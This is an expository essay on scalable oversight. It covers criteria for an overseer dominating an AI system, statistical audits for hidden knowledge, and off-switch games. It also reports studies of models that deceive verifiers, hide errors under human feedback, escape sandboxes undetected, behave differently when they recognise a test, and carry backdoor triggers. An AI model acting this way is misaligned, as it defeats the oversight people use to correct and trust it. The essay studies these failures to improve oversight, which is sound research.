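Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. Zhang and colleagues compare this with multiplying the matrices directly, for the same total effort. They assume the person would multiply correctly 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a false claim could be as high as 6.2%, which misses the target. But if direct multiplication were half as mentally demanding as they assume, it would also meet both targets.

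The method works well here because one random check has a good chance of exposing any error. If a conference schedule broke only one of its 100 requirements, a random check would have just a 1% chance of exposing the problem. With c = 0.9, the person would need 332 checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule would be close to zero. For the program with a 64-bit trap, even a person who never made mistakes would have to try about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ random inputs.

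Zhang and colleagues have not measured a or c with human reviewers. Their simulations, in which one model questioned another, don't test the theorem because they left out the prescribed checks and the running score. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. On a harder set of questions, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones.

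### Beliefs, answers and real models

| Construction | Overseer | Rivals | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | A person with an AI estimator | Any prover strategy, if the estimator can compute more | Stable arguments, correct final judgments | Correct answers earn the prover more on average |
| Heuristic estimators | An algorithm that weighs arguments | The same algorithm with fewer arguments | Someone can build the algorithm | None yet; the aim is unpredictable errors |
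| Method of Wu and colleagues | An algorithm that reads a network's weights | Random sampling | Wide, untrained networks | The same accuracy with less computation |
| Checks of Zhang and colleagues | A fallible person | Any strategy for answering | Known limits on each kind of mistake | Limits on wrong acceptance and wrong rejection |

Error orthogonality is the closest of these to dominance, because it directly concerns how one agent's estimates relate to another's. Prover-estimator debate uses a similar condition on the estimator's beliefs, but only to reach a conclusion about the prover's answers. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the final verdict. A person who accepts a matrix product after five checks may know far less about it than the system does.

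*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) guarantees only a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, and someone must be able to observe those outcomes. Of the papers discussed here, only this one tests its guarantee on working AI agents, and the observed rates closely matched their targets.

Nobody has yet shown that any of the guarantees about beliefs holds for a trained language model. Debate and human checking also depend on what S says, so they may miss things S knows that never affect its answers. ARC's approach could in principle find such knowledge because it examines the network itself, but its theorems so far cover only untrained networks.

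## Testing whether the system still knows something the overseer does not

People who can't prove that O dominates S can still look for evidence that it doesn't. They collect questions whose answers they know, record O's and S's estimates, and check whether using both sets of estimates predicts the answers better than using O's alone. If it does, anyone who takes the record as a guide should conclude that O does not dominate S on questions of that kind. Finding no improvement is much weaker evidence that O dominates S, because the record may be too short or S's knowledge may follow a pattern that the check can't detect.

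### Swapping the system's estimates

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a simple check of this sort to compare doctors with a risk score. Applied to O and S, it has four steps:

1. Pair up questions on which O gave the same estimate.
2. Calculate S's total error on these questions, for example with the Brier score.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap S's two estimates if it lands heads, and calculate the total error again.
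4. Repeat step 3 about a thousand times and find the fraction of repeats in which the error is lower than S's real error, counting ties as half.

If S adds nothing to O's estimates, it doesn't matter which question in a pair each of S's estimates belongs to, so S's real error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the swapped ones. The fraction of swaps with an error at least as low as the real one is the p-value, the probability that S would do this well by luck. A fraction near zero suggests that S could tell apart questions that O treated alike.

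In the earlier example of two tests with independent errors, a swap changes S's error only if one claim in the pair is true, the other is false, and S's results on them differ. In 1,000 pairs, S would be right about both claims in about 77 such pairs and wrong about both in about 1, so the p-value would be practically zero. If S's result were instead O's result flipped with probability 1/18, there would be about 5 pairs of each kind, and the check would correctly find no evidence that S knows something O does not.

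Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. The minimum needed to reach it is four pairs of this kind with S right in all of them, which gives 1/32, or about 0.03. With independent errors, about 100 claims would typically provide four such pairs. But if S's only advantage is knowing which one program in every thousand contains a trap, getting four pairs would take about 4,000 programs. Similarly, if people examine 1,000 randomly chosen programs that O approved and find no traps, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of approved programs contain traps.

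The check can also miss a pattern completely. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, a high forecast from S made a claim more likely to be true when O's forecast was high and less likely when O's forecast was low. Swapping tends to raise S's error in the first group and lower it by the same amount in the second, so the changes cancel out in the total. Running the check separately in each group would reveal the pattern, as long as people also count an unusually high error as a sign of knowledge.

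The test can also give a false alarm if people record only whether O approved or rejected each action, because S may then seem to add information that was already in O's probabilities.

### Less accurate but still informative

In the 2023 study, the doctors correspond to S and the risk score to O. Alur and colleagues examined records of 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with digestive tract bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of the 3,617 turned out to need it, and 55% of the doctors' decisions were right. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, while the doctors caught 99%.

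The score was therefore arguably the better guide to who needed admission, but the doctors had information it did not use. For instance, doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, 44 had exactly one patient who needed admission and exactly one whom the doctors had admitted. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs (p < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 (p = 0.061), so a smaller study would have been inconclusive.

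These pairs matched on the nine facts used to compute the score, so no formula using only those facts could have captured what the doctors added. For an overseer O, matching cases on O's inputs would isolate the effect of data that O lacks, while matching on O's estimates would also detect inferences that O failed to draw.

Matching on inputs is impractical when O sees a whole image or program, because hardly any two are alike. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group together cases that no model in some class can usefully tell apart. Within each group, the covariance between any model's prediction and the outcome is at most α in size. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and such groups are a form of multicalibration.) If the expert's forecasts have covariance c with the outcome inside a group, then the best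 straight-line prediction from those forecasts has a squared error at least

4c² − 2α

lower than any model in the class. In the example of two tests, take the claims on which O's test is positive, and count S's result as 1 or 0. Then c is 0.038 and α is 0, so S's result must reduce the error by at least 0.0058. The actual reduction is 0.012.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. The radiologists and algorithms did about equally well overall. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 X-rays as positive, and the radiologists could still distinguish many of the patients in this group who had the condition from those who did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those without the condition, while still detecting 84.0% of those with it. This evidence is weaker than it looks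 because the "true" answers were the majority verdicts of five other radiologists, so a habit that radiologists share would count as knowledge.

### What the extra information is worth

A low p-value shows that S adds something, but not whether it matters. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the value of the addition. Let R be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees certain estimates and knows how they relate to the truth. The value that S adds to O is

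R(O and S) − R(O).

In the earlier approval example, this is 0.39 − 0.10 = 0.29 per claim. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that an AI's value as an assistant depends on what it adds to the human's information, and that its standalone value is typically the wrong measure.

Guo and colleagues estimate the value from data by training one predictor on the first agent's decisions and another on both agents' decisions, then comparing the payoffs from acting on each predictor's output. A predictor that is too simple will miss some of the information, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that S adds nothing.

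They also used this method on chest X-rays, but took the correct answers from blood tests, so radiologists' shared habits could not affect them. Each of five AI models provided useful information that the radiologists' written reports lacked, and the reports likewise added to what each model provided.

O may not make good use of S's beliefs even when it can see them. In a study of faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the recorded information, and the judgments of people working alone contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before deciding, their judgments contained only about 30%.

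Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's help. Their two AI models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but only the first used two facts that people couldn't interpret. Its predictions therefore added more information to people's own estimates. With an explanation that highlighted where the AI could add information, the first model cut people's errors by 6.9 percentage points and the second by 5.3. The models' accuracy alone would not have predicted this difference.

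### Knowledge that a model does not state

All of these checks use only what each side said or decided. An overseer that repeats S's stated estimates will pass them, because those estimates add nothing to O's own, even if S knows much more than it has stated.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much language models know without expressing it. For each question they collected right and wrong answers and formed every pair of one right and one wrong answer. They scored a model's knowledge as

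K = the fraction of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score.

The scores from outside the model were the probability that it would write the answer and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked if the answer was correct. The score from inside came from a simple linear classifier, trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right.

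For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Its most likely answer was "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The answers considered formed eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the right one higher in 3 pairs, and its probability of replying "True" did so in 5. The inside score ranked the right answer higher in all 8.

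Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the inside score measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, and nobody has explained the difference. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An overseer that only asked the model questions would almost never have seen these answers.

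We can reasonably credit the models with this knowledge, because a linear classifier trained on other questions could hardly have supplied the answers itself. But the models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the questions covered only four kinds of fact, such as the author of a book. The gap also looks more like a failure to retrieve facts than concealment.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret.

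The best methods didn't require access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it finish the sentence. In another, they had the model write the *user's* next message, because its secrecy training applied mainly to its own replies. Reading the model's internal activity also consistently helped the auditor, but less. A weak overseer can thus sometimes learn what a stronger system withholds. However, the researchers told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, which real overseers may not know.

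Answers to direct questions may also conflict with what a system does. The UK's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An overseer that relied only on the model's written reasoning, or only on its answers, would have had an incomplete picture of what the model believed.

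### Overseers facing stronger systems

Researchers have also measured how often weaker models succeed in overseeing stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They rated each model in each role using Elo scores, which come from chess. An overseer with score E_O beats a system with score E_S with probability

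1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400)).

They then modelled how these scores rise with a model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The table gives their estimates for a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
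| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched across the 400-point gap and each gains one point in the game for every point of general ability. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, all of them succeed 52% of the time.

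In debate, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges did better. In the code game, the attacker's score rose much faster than the overseer's because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker ones. The overseer also won whenever the backdoor didn't work, so its win rate isn't a direct measure of what it knew about the code.

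AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested had no safeguards, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

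### People who defer too much

An overseer who believes that S is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always correct, then asked them to judge its answers. In the first study, 192 people talked with GPT-4 about difficult questions that it answered correctly 75% of the time. Some first read arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

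An earlier and more encouraging study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, found that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked with the model for more than one turn. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

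A person can beat a model by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person guessed on the rest, they would get 30% + 0.7 × 50% = 65% right. If they deferred to the model instead, they would get 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5% right, beating the model without catching any errors on questions they couldn't already answer. This advantage disappears as models come to know everything the person knows. A useful test therefore has to compare the overseer with someone who always accepts S's answer.

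### A second model as a checker

An overseer doesn't always have to be more capable than S to notice its mistakes. In a method from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a second model reads the first model's answer, and the researchers calculate how surprising the second model finds it. If the answer has T tokens (words or parts of words) and the checker gives the t-th one probability p_t, the surprise is

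exp(−(1/T) × Σ_t log p_t).

An answer of three tokens, each with probability 0.5, scores 2. If the last token instead has probability 0.01, the score is about 7.4. A high score suggests that the answer is wrong.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one 73% of the time. When the score was the first model's uncertainty about its own answer, the figure was 59%. How far apart the two models were in capability made no clear difference, and models of equal size from different developers could check each other. When OLMo-7B answered and Qwen-7B checked, the figure reached 90%, though Qwen was the more accurate model, answering 72% of the questions correctly compared with OLMo's 56%. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker did help.

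Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method also depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both learned the same error from similar training data, the checker would not assign the wrong answer a low probability.

### Questions without known answers

Nearly all these measurements, like any track record, require the right answers, which people lack for the actions where oversight matters most. People can calculate the checker's surprise without the answers, but they can test how reliable it is only on questions whose answers they know.

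Researchers can work around this by choosing questions that specialists can answer but O can't, as Recchia and colleagues did, or by planting a secret in S, as Cywiński and colleagues did. They then have to assume that an overseer that handles these gaps in its knowledge will also handle gaps that no specialist can fill.

O's own decisions can also hide outcomes, because if O blocks an action, people may never learn whether it would have done harm. The record then covers only actions O allowed. The hospital study largely avoided this problem because the researchers could see whether patients the doctors had sent home came back within 30 days. O could allow a random sample of the actions it would otherwise have blocked, but only where a mistake would be tolerable.

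### Systems that recognise a test

The checks also assume that S behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them. In an informal experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

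If S recognises a test, it could make O look good in two ways. It could tell O everything it knows during the test, so that O's estimates include its knowledge, and mislead O afterwards. It could also hide its knowledge during the test, so that its estimates add nothing to O's. Either way, the test would find nothing that S knows and O doesn't. A positive result is harder to fake, because S can't keep predicting answers it has no information about. Test awareness therefore mainly undermines negative results, which are what people would use to justify relying on O.

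Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded from its internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the report gives little or no information on how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and without this information nobody can correct the test results for it.

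## What follows for oversight if the criterion holds, and what does not

Christiano argues that if people have established that O dominates S, O can safely train S, at least on the actions that O judges.

### The reward argument

Let a and b be two actions open to S. The argument has five steps.

1. O rewards each action with its estimate of how good the action is, so a earns 𝔼_O[U(a)] and b earns 𝔼_O[U(b)].
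2. S takes the action with the higher reward. Say that this is a.
3. O's estimate of a's advantage over b is therefore positive: 𝔼_O[U(a) − U(b)] > 0.
4. By dominance, people who learn only this expect the true advantage to be whatever they expect O's estimate of it to be, which is positive.
5. They therefore also expect a to be better than b.

Step 1 assumes that O and the people relying on it mean the same thing by "good". Step 2 assumes that training has worked, so that S takes the action with the higher reward and can't raise its reward in some other way, such as by altering the record. Step 3 assumes that O's estimates are consistent. A person who rates a and b on separate days may give a the higher mark and still prefer b when comparing them directly.

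The conclusion is also only relative, so if a and b are both harmful, a is merely the less harmful one. O should therefore always include doing nothing among the options. The argument also doesn't help if S never comes up with the best action.

Total Trust is sometimes enough for step 4. Suppose people fix the list of actions in advance and S picks the one with the highest reward. They then learn from S's choice only which action O rates highest, and people who totally trust O are already willing to let O choose.

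But S usually writes its own options. A program that S submits is one of countless programs it could have written, and why it chose this one depends on what it believes. People then need

𝔼[U(a) − U(b) | 𝔼_O[U(a) − U(b)] > 0 and S chose a] > 0.

Dominance gives them this if S's choice is a nice property of the two sides' beliefs. Total Trust gives it only if O's estimate already takes into account that S chose the action. O would have to estimate the quality of the programs S would choose to submit, not the usual quality of programs of this kind.

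### When S knows which approvals are wrong

The earlier example of two tests shows how wrong O can be when the criterion fails. Take 20,000 possible actions, half of them good. O's test still errs 5% of the time, but S's now errs only 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. O's test passes 9,500 good actions and 500 bad ones, so O announces a probability of 0.95 that each is good, which is right on average. Of these 10,000 actions, 95 good ones and 495 bad ones fail S's test. If S offers only these 590, O still announces 0.95 for each, but only about 16% are good.

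The same overseer does worse as S improves.

| Error rate of S's test | Actions that pass O's test and fail S's | Fraction of these that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 | 68% |
| 1% | 590 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% |

Suppose, as before, that approving a good action gains 1 and approving a bad one loses 15. On average, approving an action that passes both tests gains 0.99, and approving one of the 590 loses 12.4. If more than about 7% of S's submissions come from the 590, approving everything that passes O's test loses on average.

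Everything that passes O's test earns 0.95, so the reward neither favours nor penalises these actions. Bad actions may also be easier to produce, as copying a story is easier than writing one. Arbital states the requirement from S's side. If O's reward is an efficient estimate relative to S, then S can't distinguish maximising reward from maximising what is good. Here S can, because it can predict that O's estimates for the 590 are too high.

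### Learning from people who see less than the system

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves results about reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people giving feedback see only part of what S does. In the paper's model, a person sees some trace of each run, such as a log, and forms a belief about the rest. They then compare pairs of runs and tend to prefer the one they believe went better. The training method assumes that the person saw everything.

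Let J be how well S's way of acting really does on average, and J_obs how well it appears to do, given the person's beliefs. If each run always leaves the same trace, then with unlimited comparisons training favours whatever has the highest J_obs. The two quantities differ by the person's errors:

J_obs = J + (average overestimation) − (average underestimation).

Suppose the behaviour that training favours has a higher estimated value, J_obs, than the truly best behaviour, but a lower true value, J. Errors in people's estimates must then account for the difference. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with the truly best behaviour, people must overestimate the favoured behaviour more, underestimate it less, or both. They call the first deceptive inflation and the second, which comes with a loss of true value, overjustification.

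Their first example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. To put numbers on it, suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −2, and a hidden failure −4, because nobody knows to fix it. The assistant can also skip the installation, which is worth 0 and leaves the log empty, just as a hidden failure does. If the person thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability p, they value it at −4p. Reporting errors is worth 2 and looks like 2. Hiding them is worth 1 but looks like

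0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4p) = 3 − 2p,

so training favours hiding whenever p is below one half. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the assistant switched from hiding to reporting exactly where the theory predicted.

Being more suspicious also has a drawback. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation produces no output in the log. If the person doubts that no output means success, the assistant learns to print long logs that the person would rather not read. They compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

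The errors cancel out on average if the person is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how S behaves. Such a person would set p to 1 for an assistant that always hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

A more practical remedy leaves the person's view as it is and changes how the training method interprets the feedback. If designers know what the person believes after each trace, they can look for values that would explain the person's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine these values up to an added constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all differences in value that average to zero under every belief the person might form. It is not zero in the installation example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Designers can learn only an average of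 the two values from the feedback, so the method could wrongly conclude that success with hidden errors is worth a great deal. In the logging example the ambiguity is zero, and small mistakes about the person's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

Lang and colleagues simulated four cases, and ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them. Training that modelled the person's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. They knew the simulated person's beliefs exactly, but real people's beliefs vary and rarely cover everything that happened. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

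This approach corrects O's judgments before they reach S, rather than making O dominate S. The people making the corrections therefore have to know how O goes wrong.

### Does more information for the overseer always help?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a simple model of when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person is rational and fully informed, and the robot has the same goals as the person, the robot loses nothing by waiting.

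In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) keep the shared aims but let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI system knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

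| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always waits, the person does best by allowing code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The two do better, with an average of 1.75, if the system runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So a system with exactly the right aims, working with a rational person, does best by sometimes bypassing them.

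Garber and colleagues prove that if the person's observations make the system's redundant, some best strategy has the system always wait, so always waiting causes no loss. If the person's observations are the redundant ones, some best strategy has the system never wait. An overseer that knows everything relevant that the system knows can therefore keep the final say without loss, while other overseers may lose something by keeping it.

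Between these extremes, giving either side more information never lowers the best average the two can achieve together, but it can make the system defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the system always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average is 1. If the person sees the whole number, the average rises to 1.33, but the system now runs one type of code without asking. When it does ask, the person can infer that the code is of the other type and block the one disastrous combination. Letting the system send messages can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the system from always waiting to almost never waiting, although a system that can report everything it saw can always wait.

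These results assume that the person understands what they can infer from being asked. If they ignore this, more information can lower even the average. Suppose a system has one of two updates for one of three machines, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Machine | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +3 | −4 |
| 3 | −5 | −1 |

If the person knows only whether they have machine 3, they block updates there and allow them on the other two, where updates average +0.25. The system asks only when it has update A and otherwise switches itself off, which gives an overall average of 0.67. If the person learns exactly which machine they have, they also block updates on machine 2, where the updates average −0.5. This loses the +3 from update A, and the overall average falls to 0.33. A system that wanted only to help this person would therefore have a reason to withhold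 the machine number.

An overseer can also be useful without knowing more than S in general. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch model to many steps. At each step, the AI system chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust it or check. In one simulation, the system crossed a grid where lava had appeared after its training. The simulated person knew nothing about the goal and, when asked, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The system learned to ask when it was near lava, and with the person's help it avoided the lava and reached the goal.

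Overman and Bayati also prove that if the system gains by acting more independently, the person does not lose, provided that a single shared quantity tracks what either side gains by changing its own behaviour and that asking is burdensome enough. Designers would have to set the rewards so that both conditions hold.

### Situations the system has not met

The reward argument covers only actions that O judges. To illustrate what it leaves out, Christiano uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes published as a factoring challenge. Suppose a system behaves well until it sees the two factors, and then acts against its users. Nobody shows it the factors during training, so all its actions then are good and O is right to reward them.

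O can dominate S throughout. The trigger is a fact about how S works, and S need not have any belief about it, so O may know everything S believes and still not know about the trigger.

Adversarial training is a common precaution in which a second system looks for inputs that make S misbehave, and developers train S on those inputs. Here the second system would have to factor RSA-2048 to find such an input. Christiano suggests letting it describe an input instead, for example as "S sees the factors of RSA-2048". O then looks inside S and judges how S would act in any situation that fits the description. The rules must exclude descriptions such as "S has killed everyone", because no system could count as behaving acceptably in that situation. This method requires more of O than dominance does, since O has to work out what S would believe and do in hypothetical situations.

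The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating how likely a given search process is to find a catastrophic input, even when the search never finds one. That probability depends heavily on the process. A process that guesses primes of the right size has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of hitting a factor of RSA-2048. An accurate estimate based on that process would be reassuring, even though somebody might publish the factors the next day. The process therefore has to give such events a realistic probability.

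### Choosing among many systems

Developers may train many systems and keep the one that scores best. Suppose one system in 1,000 is harmful in a way that O can't detect, and that such a system outscores all the harmless ones because it has learned to exploit O. If developers train one system, the risk is 0.1%. If they train 1,000 and keep the best, the risk is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

O may dominate each of the 1,000 systems and still give the winner a 0.1% chance of being harmful, because neither O's beliefs nor the winner's reflect the fact that it beat 999 others. If the criterion covers the whole selection process, as Christiano proposes, O must put the chance at 63%, which requires knowing how many systems there were and why this one won.

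### Bad arguments and a corrupted overseer

O may believe something because of an argument that was selected to be convincing. Suppose S can choose among a million arguments for a false claim, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fooling O. About ten would work, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. People who know this learn almost nothing from hearing that S has convinced O, so from their vantage point O does not dominate S. But people who don't know it may conclude that O does dominate S and be fooled too. The definition doesn't rule out bad persuasion, so how well it protects people depends on how well they understand O's weaknesses.

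Showing the people inside O only small, simple inputs may not prevent this. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano notes that a team of such people may behave badly in unusual cases even if each member is well protected.

HCH is especially exposed to this because so many people take part in it. Christiano worries that ideas could spread among them because they are good at spreading, and could come to form a harmful process that nobody intended. He proposes a filter that checks each answer before HCH returns it. The filter asks HCH for the most useful argument that something in the full record of questions and answers is harmful, then asks whether, given that argument, the record really is a problem. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the vote goes against the record, HCH returns a blank. Smaller filters check HCH's answers to the filter's questions in turn.

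Dominance would make the filter work. A process trying to corrupt an answer must contain some information about why the attempt would succeed. If the filtered procedure dominates smaller unfiltered ones, it has that information too and can block the answer.

The three votes add protection only if they fail separately. Suppose an ordinary computation turns harmful with probability one in a million, and each check needs 100 times as much work and so fails with probability 1 in 10,000. If failures are independent, at least two of the three checks fail about three times in 100 million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three checks, such as a passage that corrupts anyone who reads it, they fail together about once in 100,000, which is ten times the risk the filter was meant to reduce. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that using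 several safety techniques gives much more protection than using one only if they don't tend to fail in the same conditions.

### What counts as good

The reward argument takes U as given. Suppose everyone agrees that an action would save ten hours of work and expose four private records. Someone who counts each exposed record as one lost hour values the action at 10 − 4 = 6, and someone who counts it as three values the action at 10 − 12 = −2. O can dominate S on every factual question from both people's vantage points, but O's reward can't match both values. Each person could apply their own weights to O's estimates of the hours and records, but somebody still has to choose the weights for the reward that trains S.

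Everyone might also be wrong about what is good. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in ways that give us reason to doubt them. If U stands for what is actually good, and people's beliefs about it contain such an error, an overseer that shares the error can pass the dominance test, while one that has corrected it may fail because it disagrees with the people judging it.

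### Is it enough not to expect failure?

Christiano defends a subjective criterion by arguing that dominance removes one reason to expect something bad. This is a good answer to the worry that S will use what it knows to trick O.

Dominance is a weaker answer to someone deciding whether to deploy S. Suppose people put the risk of disaster at 20%, with 15 percentage points from S knowing something that O doesn't and 5 from everything else, including hidden triggers and mistaken values. Dominance removes the 15 points, but the remaining 5% risk could still be far too high.

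People can also be wrong about whether O dominates S from their own vantage point, because nobody can check every property Φ. If they are 90% confident in their argument for dominance, and the risk is still 20% if the argument fails, the total is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

More evidence for dominance can bring this down to 5%, but reducing it further would require evidence about the other risks.
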